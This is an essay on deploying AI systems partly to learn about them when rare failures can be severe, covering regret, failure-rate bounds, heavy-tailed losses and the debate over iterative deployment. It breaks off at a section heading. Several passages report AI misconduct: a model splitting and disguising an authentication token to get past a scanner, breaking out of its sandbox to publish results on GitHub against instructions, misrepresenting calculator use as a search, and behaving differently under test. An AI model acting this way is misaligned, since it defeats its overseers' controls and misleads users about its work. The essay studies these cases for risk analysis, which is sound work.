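# Exploratory deployment of AI systems when rare failures can be severe

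## What it means to deploy a system in order to learn about it

Exploratory deployment means putting an AI system to real use partly to find out how it behaves. For example, a hospital might let a new triage model sort a few patients a day, or a software company might give some of its own staff an unreleased coding agent. This is useful because much about a system becomes apparent only once people rely on it for real work. However, some systems fail rarely but very badly, so the most informative use may also be the one that causes serious harm.

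Before each use, or each widening of access, someone chooses between the system and a *safe default*, the known alternative whose outcome people can tolerate. For the hospital, this is the nurse who sorted patients before. Choosing the safe default in a particular case is *abstention*, and it yields no evidence about the system in that case. *Adaptive deployment* means repeatedly deciding how widely to use a system, based on what its use so far has shown. A *trial deployment* is real but limited use, meant to produce evidence for a later decision.

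Developers, users and regulators all face this choice. A regulator that licenses a system for ten hospitals and waits for results before licensing it for a hundred is in effect running a trial deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of firms adopting AI while the technology improves quickly, treats a pilot as a way for a firm to build capability while keeping the option not to deploy. In the model, a pilot is the best choice only if that capability is worth enough relative to the pilot's cost and the operating value the firm forgoes by not deploying fully. The firm worries about committing too early to a technology that will soon improve. When a single use can do enormous harm, that harm could happen during the pilot, so the pilot itself needs to be justified.

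### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1930s. It is called the *multi-armed bandit*, after slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payoffs and must repeatedly choose which one to play. *Exploitation* means staying with the option that has done best so far. *Exploration* means using another option partly to learn about it, even when a known alternative looks better now. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the original motivation to clinical trials, in a 1933 paper by Thompson, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for the next patient.

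The patients in a trial are real patients, so exploration has a price. *Regret* measures it, as the gap between what a decision-maker obtained and what the best policy would have obtained. Suppose there are $K$ options. Write $G_i$ for the total that option $i$ would have paid if the decision-maker had picked it at every step, and $G$ for the total that the decision-maker's actual choices paid. The regret is then

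$$\text{regret} = \max(G_1, \dots, G_K) - G.$$

The first term is the total reward the single best option would have produced over the whole run, and the second is the total reward from the actual choices. When each option's rewards are random draws around a fixed average, a simpler version of the measure is enough. It multiplies the number of times the decision-maker picks each inferior option by how far that option's average falls short of the best, then adds up the results. If one treatment cures 60 percent of patients and another 50 percent, giving the worse one to 200 patients results in 20 fewer cures on average.

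Regret counts the losses from every round, not just whether the final choice is right. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for this: people act on the algorithm's choices from the first round, without waiting for it to settle. The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, which means that the average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. This allows a good deal of early exploration, provided that the mistakes are of ordinary size.

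Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, drop that proviso, and their model is the closest formal match to the deployment decision. In each round an agent sees an input and either abstains, for a certain reward of 0, or *commits*, which means it runs a policy it already has. Committing can bring a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent observes only the result of the action it took, so abstaining teaches it nothing about what committing would have brought. It can still learn because the model also assumes that the policy does well on familiar inputs and that similar inputs bring similar rewards.

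In this model, abstaining when committing would have been better adds at most 1 to regret per round, while committing when abstaining was right can add any amount. This asymmetry doesn't arise when a website uses a bandit algorithm to choose which advertisement to show next, so methods that work well for advertisements need to be re-examined before anyone applies them to a system that can do serious harm.

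### How deployment differs from training and testing

In the technical literature, "safe exploration" usually refers to a different problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the phrase for a danger in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a program has to try actions that look worse than the best one it knows, or it will never find better ones. The worst result in a video game is a lost score, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. Common methods at the time explored by acting at random or by assuming the best about untried actions, and did not try to avoid disaster. The remedies the paper listed included exploring in a simulator and letting the program explore freely only where someone could still rescue it, as with a quadcopter high above the ground.

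In exploratory deployment, people explore how an algorithm behaves, whereas in reinforcement learning the algorithm explores its environment. Operators can still explore a model that has finished training and never takes a random action, because they do not know what it will do.

Developers still face the training-time problem. OpenAI's August 2026 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dealt largely with the security of research environments. OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while staff hardened those environments, and that it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Three months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, where the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal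 deployment and external deployment. Exploratory deployment, as the term is used here, can begin with internal deployment, as soon as a company's own staff start using the model for their work.

Testing before release also differs from exploratory deployment, though less sharply. A test puts the system through chosen situations in which a failure should do little harm. It is the natural first step, since nobody should learn from patients what a test could have shown. However, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why most tests are poor evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use. Test suites cover too few of the ways people use a model. Evaluators often pick prompts because they are likely to cause trouble, which distorts any estimate of frequency. And models sometimes recognize a test and behave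 differently.

The remedy Williams and colleagues studied is to take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply, have the new model write its own, and count the misbehavior. It works fairly well for common failures. When the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. But it badly underestimated one failure, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. This occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, some 21 times the predicted rate.

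Simulating deployment can measure failure rates only down to a limit, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, puts at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of a million. The method also counts failures without measuring their severity, so a correct forecast of 35 failures in 100,000 replies leaves open how much harm the worst of them will do. And it used about 1.3 million conversations from earlier releases, so this kind of testing depends on deployments that have already taken place.

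A hospital can take a similar half-measure by running the triage model without showing the nurse its answers, then comparing them with the nurse's own. This is still testing, and it doesn't show what happens once staff act on the model's advice.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn from real use. It describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which the company first put to limited, monitored use internally. Earlier models had stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it looked for other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them at runtime.

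The existing pre-deployment tests had not captured such behavior. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and restored limited access. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is good evidence that limited use can expose failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that limited use is safe. The failures that occurred happened to be ones the company could withstand, and one too severe to withstand would also have been discovered only when it occurred.

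Another incident with the same model shows that a test can have public consequences. During an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. When judging risk, what a failure can affect matters more than whether the exercise is called a test or a deployment.

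### Rare, large and irrecoverable losses

A loss can be rare, large or irreversible, and these properties can easily occur separately, though discussions of catastrophic failure tend to conflate them. Calculator hacking is rare, and each case does little harm. The GitHub posting was also a small loss, but it could not be undone. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A firm that loses a year's profit to a faulty trading program has suffered a large loss, but may well earn it back.

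An *irrecoverable loss* is one that no later success can make up for. This condition is stricter than irreversibility, since an embarrassing disclosure cannot be undone but later gains can outweigh it. Liaw and Plaut give the example of a deadly crash, for which a self-driving car cannot compensate by driving more safely afterwards. They point out that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions assumes such losses cannot happen, for instance by bounding the rewards or letting the learner start afresh after each episode. Under that assumption, a learner can safely try everything because it can always make up for its losses later.

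The rarer failures are, the longer an operator must wait to see one. The average loss also depends heavily on how the sizes of losses are distributed. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore in the average. The *tail index*, written $\alpha$, measures how fast the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. For large $x$, the chance of a loss above $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so raising $x$ tenfold makes a loss above it about a hundred times less likely when $\alpha$ is 2, but only about ten times less likely when $\alpha$ is 1. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, because each tenfold increase in size adds at least as much to the average as the one before it.

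A heavy tail does not by itself make a loss irrecoverable. Liaw and Plaut note that ordinary exploration remains valid under heavy tails as long as the expected reward of every action stays bounded. That is right for a learner that can continue after any series of losses. A hospital or company may not be able to, because a single loss can end its operations even when the distribution of losses has a finite average.

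### A running example

Suppose that an operator can use an AI system or fall back on a safe default, which counts as 0. Each use of the system gains 1 over the safe default. One use in 1,000 fails, and a failure costs at least 100. Above that minimum the losses follow a *Pareto distribution*, the standard textbook form of a heavy tail:

$$P(\text{loss} > x \mid \text{failure}) = \left(\frac{100}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge 100.$$

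The operator knows the gain, the failure rate and the minimum loss, but not the tail index $\alpha$. Gains and losses can be measured in dollars, hours of work or any other unit that makes them comparable.

A real operator would also have to estimate the failure rate, and failures might come in clusters because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. But $\alpha$, the only unknown left in the example, is the main difficulty. It determines whether a steady gain of 1 outweighs the losses from failures, and only failures provide information about it. After a thousand uses that go well, the operator still knows no more about how bad a failure can get.

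The next use will therefore most likely yield 1, and the operator will learn nothing about the tail. There is a one in 1,000 chance that it will instead cause a loss of unknown size, which would provide some evidence for later decisions. The expected gain from using what one has learned in a later decision is the *value of information*. The operator should weigh this along with the immediate gain and the possible loss. An operator who stops for good receives 0 from then on and learns nothing more, even if the system was worth using all along. Given what its use so far has shown, and with the safe default still available, under what conditions is the next trial use worth its risk?

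## Why ending exploration has a cost

An operator who stops using a system avoids its failures but loses what further use would have taught. The case for continued exploration is that this loss can be greater than the harm from the failures. It assumes that some facts about a system appear only in use, that the operator can change later decisions in response to them, and that the gain from those better decisions outlasts the trial.

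### A two-state example

A small example without a heavy tail shows how the premises combine. Suppose the safe default again counts as 0 and reveals nothing about the system. The system is either good, gaining 1 in each period of use, or bad, losing 3. The operator considers the two equally likely, and one period of use reveals which is true.

Taken alone, the trial period is a bad bet:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3) = -1.$$

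An operator who looks only at the coming period will refuse it. The operator then learns nothing, faces the same odds in the next period, and refuses again, so even a good system is never used.

An operator who looks $T$ periods ahead can use the system once, keep it if it is good and return to the safe default if it is bad. A good system then brings in $T$ altogether, while a bad one costs 3 once. The average result is

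$$\tfrac{1}{2}T - \tfrac{1}{2}(3) = \frac{T-3}{2},$$

so the trial breaks even at three periods and pays over any longer horizon. With ten periods it is worth 3.5 on average, although half of all such trials still end in a loss.

After the trial, $T-1$ periods remain. An operator who knows the state gains 1 in each of them if the system is good, which has probability 1/2, while an operator who doesn't know it can do no better than abstain. Calculated separately from the trial's expected loss of 1, the information is therefore worth $(T-1)/2$, or 4.5 with ten periods. It has this value only because the operator can choose differently after the trial. A hospital contracted to use the system for all ten periods would learn just as much from the first one, but its expected loss would be 10.

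A reliable test that revealed the state before any use would be better still, because it would spare the operator the loss from a bad system, saving 1.5 on average. If the test costs less than this, the operator should test the system rather than run a trial, so the case for a trial depends on what tests can't reveal.

### Failures that testing missed

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes several such failures. The most serious involved a tool made by the health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics,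 a treatment for sepsis. Past records contained that information, but it was not available for patients not yet diagnosed.

The other examples did less harm. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it.

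These cases support the premise that use reveals new facts, but better testing could have revealed most of these facts too. Testers could have found Sydney's problems by holding a long conversation with it. A silent run, like the one the hospital did with its triage model, would probably have exposed the cases the sepsis tool missed. The advantage of real use is often that users do things the testers never thought of.

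OpenAI had the same experience with GPT-3, the language model it opened to outside developers in 2020. Its staff had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), they later stopped hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. They also found that existing benchmarks often did not reflect the risks they saw in practice.

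As a precaution, OpenAI had capped the length of the model's output, because people running influence operations had previously written long articles by hand. A pilot with a small number of customers showed that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and staff came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger. This is a good example of a trial changing a later decision. However, the account comes from OpenAI and describes a policy that served its business. The company could also find and stop this kind of misuse after it had begun.

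### Why underrated systems stay underrated

In the two-state example, a single period of use reveals which state is the true one. Real evidence is noisier, and some of the resulting mistakes are never corrected. Suppose the operator learns about the system only from a report at the end of each of twenty periods of use, and each report has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

If the first report on a bad system is wrongly favorable, the operator uses the system again, loses another 3 and will probably get a correct report. The operator loses an average of about 3.3 from this mistake before a later report reveals it. If the first report on a good system is wrongly unfavorable, the operator drops the system and forgoes a gain of 1 in each of the nineteen remaining periods. An unused system produces no reports, so the operator never discovers the mistake.

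The operator who drops the good system is making the right decision on the evidence. After one bad report, the chance that the system is good has fallen to one in ten. Even if a second trial could settle the question for certain, it would lose 0.8 on average, since $0.1 \times 19 - 0.9 \times 3 = -0.8$. But in one case out of ten, dropping the system means permanently giving up a good one.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. They showed that anyone who repeats what has worked and avoids what has not will become biased against risky and novel alternatives, even if they don't dislike risk. The bias shrinks when people adapt more slowly or remember less reliably, because they then give a disappointing option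 more chances, but they also persist longer with options that really are poor.

Partial avoidance can have the same effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two payoffs average above 0, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The learner's average over all the draws then has an expected value of −0.141, and it is negative for about 59 percent of such learners.

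This happens because more draws follow a lucky start than an unlucky one. Ten further draws shrink a first average of 1 to an expected 1/6, but a single further draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and disappears as samples accumulate. Learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability avoid it on average, but in the normal case most of them still end up underestimating the option.

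Denrell supports the effect with experiments and field data, including data on the risks that company executives take. It is less clear how well the effect carries over to AI systems with rare failures, because a normal distribution, unlike rare failures, makes good and bad surprises equally common. The system in the running example fails once in 1,000 uses, so about 90 percent of 100-use trials will contain no failure, and most operators will overrate the system at first. The hot stove effect will apply to the minority who see a failure early, while the others will discover their mistake through a failure of unknown severity.

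Stopping can also destroy knowledge that an operator already has. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model an organization that accepts or rejects a series of related opportunities. Each acceptance makes its information for later decisions more precise, and each rejection resets that precision to a baseline. A complete reset is too strong an assumption for a company that keeps logs and incident reports, but the company may still lose knowledge during a long pause if staff who know the system's quirks leave or the developer replaces the model.

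### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that technology in general suffers when people forgo trials. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) objected to a standard he called "trial without error", under which nobody may introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. In his view, people who must know how everything will turn out can do nothing new, and the steam engine would never have met this standard. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because people find and fix their faults, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also very expensive, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another.

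Wildavsky's 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, developed this into a contrast between two strategies. *Anticipation* means preventing harm before it occurs, and *resilience* means learning from harm and recovering in better shape. Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but holds that resilience is usually better. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain why in *Risk and Safety*. To anticipate well, people have to know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it requires general resources, such as knowledge, wealth and organizational capacity, to deal with problems that nobody predicted.

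Wildavsky's best point is that inaction has risks too. A safe default is an outcome that people tolerate, and it may include a good deal of harm. If the triage nurse regularly misses urgent cases, a model that catches them offers a larger gain over the default, and in the two-state example a larger gain shortens the horizon needed to justify a trial. Anyone who counts only the harm the model might do will underestimate what is lost by stopping.

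The argument is weaker where a single trial could itself cause large-scale harm. Wildavsky saw trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid or reduce big ones, which assumes that people can tell beforehand which dangers are small. Resilience likewise assumes that whoever suffers the harm will still have the means to recover. Wildavsky took this problem into account in his 1979 letter, where he recommended guarding against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they come. An AI system that might cause a catastrophe is among the dangers he would guard against, so his general preference for trial and error gives little guidance about such a system.

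### Iterative deployment and the dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI makes a version of this argument for *iterative deployment*, the policy of releasing increasingly capable systems and using what people learn from each to make the next one safer. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the policy to an assumption about how AI progresses. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, the weak systems before the leap offer little direct evidence about the dangerous one, and developers can only practice by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need.

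OpenAI now expected AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, lessons from the current system apply to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI acknowledged that a future model's risks might become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release only tools the model had developed.

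As an example of the older view, OpenAI cited its 2019 decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, rejected this account. He said that the caution over GPT-2 had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap, and that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

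Brundage seems to be right about this. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as in a trial deployment: it first gave some news outlets a limited demonstration, then published a partial version, and months later published the full one. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake. In the two-state example, half of all trials find that the system is good, and the operator has no better way to learn this.

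Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the document treated concerns as alarmist and required "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted on them. This would be a poor rule for rare and severe failures, because there may be no such evidence until a disaster has happened.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also defends the staged release of GPT-2. He recalls that critics wanted the full model published at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. Staging the release let OpenAI test the theory that the model was harmless while it could still be switched off. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present systems, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

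Mowshowitz mainly disagrees with the assumption of continuity. He expects some new models to bring *phase changes*, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. The stakes could easily rise at the same time, since the new abilities that defeat a precaution may also make its failure more dangerous. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases that differ only slightly, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from their predecessors.

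OpenAI's more recent statements make its continuity assumption harder to rely on. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects capability jumps over the next few years to be at least as large as those of the previous three, and calls for "extreme caution". Later the same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and referred to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

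OpenAI has not given up iterative deployment, and wrote in July 2026 that its limited internal trial of a long-running model had reinforced the value of the approach. Large jumps over several years also do not prove that successive releases are discontinuous. A trial's usefulness depends on how much changes between one deployment and the next, relative to how long people need to learn from the first.

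Another objection is that developers may benefit from trials that harm other people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". In the two-state example, a developer who keeps the gains while others bear the losses will find any trial worthwhile, however bad the odds. Wildavsky noticed an opposite distortion, in which later users benefit from what a pioneer learns without sharing all of its costs. A private developer may therefore explore too much or too little, depending on whether more of the harm or more of the knowledge goes to other people.

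### What the argument assumes

The two-state example makes it possible to check how far the case for exploration depends on favorable conditions. One is that the operator can act on what the trial reveals. Suppose there is a chance $r$ that a system which proves bad nevertheless stays in use to the end, perhaps because customers have come to depend on it. A trial then pays only if

$$T > \frac{3(1-r)}{1-3r},$$

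provided that $r$ is below one third. With a one in five chance of being stuck, the required horizon doubles from three periods to six. From one third upward, no horizon is long enough. Mowshowitz draws a distinction that matters here, between models that stay on a developer's own servers and models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can withdraw the first kind, but has no means of recalling every copy of the second.

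The operator also has to learn from a trial early enough to use the result. If a trial needs $d$ periods to reveal a bad system, the operator loses 3 per period, and the required horizon grows to $3d$ periods. In some fields this delay is a serious obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. The loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the previous one.

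They regard this slowness as normal and reassuring, because they think a system has to perform well in less critical work long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. That reasonably describes how careful organizations adopt technology, but it helps only if good behavior in minor tasks is evidence of how the system will behave in major ones.

The findings from a trial can also become outdated. If there is a one-in-three chance each period that an update changes the system so much that the findings no longer apply, they last three periods on average, counting the trial itself, and the trial only breaks even. The dispute about continuity matters to this calculation because rapid and uneven progress shortens the time that findings stay useful, even when each trial is as informative as before.

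Finally, the loss from the trial has to be bounded. If a bad system loses $L$ instead of 3 in its one period of use, then with even odds the trial is worthwhile only when $T$ exceeds $L$. A loss of 300 requires more than 300 periods of later gains, and if $L$ has no upper limit, no finite horizon is sure to be enough. When failure is less likely, the comparison uses the average loss across all possible failures, weighted by the odds of a bad outcome, instead of $L$. In the running example, that average depends on the unknown tail index.

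## What a trial can show when losses are heavy-tailed

The average loss per use depends on how often the system fails and how severe the failures are. A trial can measure frequency fairly well, up to a limit set by its length. It is much worse at measuring severity when losses are heavy-tailed, because most of the average loss can come from failures too rare to occur during the trial.

### Bounding the failure rate

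Suppose for now that the operator does not know the failure rate, and that a trial of $n$ uses has passed without a failure. If the true rate is $p$ and the uses are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. A high rate makes a clean run very unlikely, so the operator can rule high rates out. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean run satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

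By the *rule of three*, after $n$ uses without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Getting the bound down to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 uses without a failure. A hospital that lets its triage model sort ten patients a day would need ten months. If the hospital stopped after 1,000 patients, a model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 37 percent chance of showing no failures.

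The rule gives a bound but doesn't say whether the bound is low enough to go ahead. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how many clean tests would justify deployment, given what a mistake would cost. Suppose a system causes harm either at rate $p$, which is unacceptable, or at half that rate, which is acceptable. A clean run favors the lower rate, because a safer system is more likely to produce one. The strength of this evidence is the ratio of the two chances:

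$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-np/2}.$$

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. If deploying an unsafe system costs $L$ times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, deployment makes sense once the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1 to $L$. An evaluator who starts from even odds therefore needs $\Lambda \le 1/L$, which requires roughly

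$$n \ge \frac{2 \ln L}{p}.$$

At a cost ratio of 100, the exact version of the formula gives 915 clean tests for a harm rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, enough only for the most common of these harms. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the cost ratio, so raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of tests.

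These figures are minimums, and it would be hard to plan a trial around them. When the unacceptable rate is one failure in 1,000 tests, the acceptable system fails once in 2,000, so it has only about a 1 percent chance of completing 9,204 tests without a failure. An evaluator who required zero failures would reject nearly every acceptable system. One who allowed some would typically need about 30,000 tests, including about 15 failures, to get equally strong evidence. Those failures should do little harm in a test, but in a trial deployment each would cause a real loss of unknown size.

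A trial with no failures also becomes weaker evidence of safety as the harm becomes rarer. With 520 tests and a harm rate of one in 100,000, seeing no failures barely changes the odds that the system is unsafe, while seeing a single failure almost doubles them.

All of this assumes that the uses are independent and resemble later ones. Kaur points out that test suites often contain families of similar prompts. If the prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they provide only about 29 percent as much information as the same number of independent prompts. A trial has the same problem when a few heavy users account for most of the activity. A clean record on one kind of input also does not put an upper bound on the failure rate for another kind. Trials are better than test suites in this respect because their inputs come from real work, though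 only from the people who take part.

The formula also takes the cost ratio $L$ as given. When losses are heavy-tailed, this is the hardest number to obtain.

### How much a failure costs in the running example

In the running example, where one use in 1,000 fails, each use gains 1 and a failure costs at least 100, only the tail index $\alpha$ is unknown. For a Pareto distribution with an index above 1, the average failure costs

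$$\frac{100\,\alpha}{\alpha - 1},$$

and the net gain per use is 1 minus a thousandth of this. The median failure, which half of all failures exceed, costs $100 \times 2^{1/\alpha}$.

| Tail index | Median failure | Average failure | Net gain per use | A loss above 10,000 occurs once in | Share of expected cost from the part of losses above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 200 | +0.8 | 10 million uses | 0.5% |
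| 1.5 | 159 | 300 | +0.7 | 1 million uses | 7% |
| 1.1 | 188 | 1,100 | −0.1 | 158,000 uses | 57% |

A system with an index of 2 is well worth using, and one with an index of 1.1 loses money. After only a handful of failures, the operator would have trouble telling which system they had, because the typical failure costs 141 at an index of 2 and 188 at an index of 1.1. The average costs differ much more because of losses the operator will probably never see in a trial. At an index of 1.1, the part of losses above 10,000 accounts for more than half of the expected cost, yet only about one use in 158,000 produces a loss that large.

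The system breaks even at an index of about 1.11. It is worth using only above that value, although ordinary failures are almost the same just above and just below it. At an index of 1, the median failure still costs only 200, but the average cost is infinite.

### Why the average from a short trial looks too good

Suppose the index is 1.1 and the operator runs a trial of 100,000 uses, which is large by most standards and will produce about 100 failures. There is still a 53 percent chance that no failure in the trial causes a loss of more than 10,000. In trials without such a loss, the average loss per failure is only about 410, and the system appears to gain almost 0.6 per use when it really loses 0.1.

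The average loss per failure recorded in a trial is correct when averaged over all possible trials. However, a few trials contain an enormous loss and record far too high an average, so most of the others record one that is too low. If a trial has a single failure, there is a 93 percent chance that the loss is below the true average of 1,100. As the number of failures grows, the chance that the recorded average is too low approaches $1/\alpha$, which is 91 percent here. Long trials therefore underestimate the average loss almost as often as short ones, though by less.

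The error also shrinks very slowly. When losses have a finite variance, halving the typical error in the average takes four times as many failures. With a tail index of 1.1, the typical error is inversely proportional to the eleventh root of the number of failures, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many.

The operator can do better by estimating the tail index directly, since moderate failures are also evidence about it. For an exact Pareto distribution, the usual estimate after $k$ failures has a standard error of about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$. Twenty failures, or about 20,000 uses, are usually enough to distinguish an index of 1.1 from an index of 2. Indices close to the break-even point are much harder to distinguish. At an index of 1.2, the average loss per failure is 600 and the system gains 0.4 per use, but telling 1.2 from 1.1 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 500 failures,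 or half a million uses.

*Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (Ahn and Kim, 2025) applies this idea to choosing the least risky of several systems, such as competing self-driving algorithms, from a limited number of simulated runs. Standard estimates of extreme risk are unreliable here because the runs rarely produce extreme losses. Ahn and Kim prove that, for sufficiently extreme losses, the system that is safest by tail index is also safest by the chance of a huge loss and by several other common risk measures. Comparing estimated tail indices also identifies that system more reliably than comparing the standard estimates.

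The method is well suited to simulation, where a crash does no harm. It is efficient because it assumes that very large losses follow the same pattern as moderate ones. This is also its weakness, because a trial can't check the assumption for losses larger than any it has produced. If the worst failures have a different cause from the ordinary ones, the estimated index may describe them poorly.

### Forecasting from near-failures

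Every estimate so far either needs failures or provides little information when there are none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more from a test without failures by measuring how close the model came to one.

Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that draws a refusal on one attempt may draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, $p$. They measure it for a few hundred queries, either by sampling many answers to each or by computing the probability of one specific harmful answer. They then convert it to a score,

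$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and makes differences among very small probabilities easier to compare.

Jones and colleagues then rank the queries by score and take the top ten. For each of these, they plot the score against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, such points fall close to a straight line for many distributions. They fit a line to the points and extend it to the scale of deployment. For 100,000 queries, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

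Suppose one query in 100 scores at least −2, a $p$ of about 0.0006, and one in 1,000 scores at least −1.5, a $p$ of about 0.011. The score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in rarity. At that rate, one query in 100,000 should score at least −0.5, a $p$ of about 0.19. The developer has seen no query with more than about a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, but should expect the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 to do so about 20 percent of the time.

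Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

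These are good results for such small samples, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to deploy. The experiments also covered deployments only up to a thousand times the size of the test. And the method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, which may not hold once people adapt their requests to get around a model's refusals.

A more basic limitation is that the forecast estimates how likely a harmful answer is, while the operator in the running example needs to know how much harm a failure does. In principle, the same approach works on losses. For a Pareto distribution, plotting the logarithm of the chance of exceeding $x$ against the logarithm of $x$ gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Fitting and extending that line is another way to estimate the tail index, but it requires actual losses, and the estimate will be wrong if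 the line bends.

### When the forecast is too low

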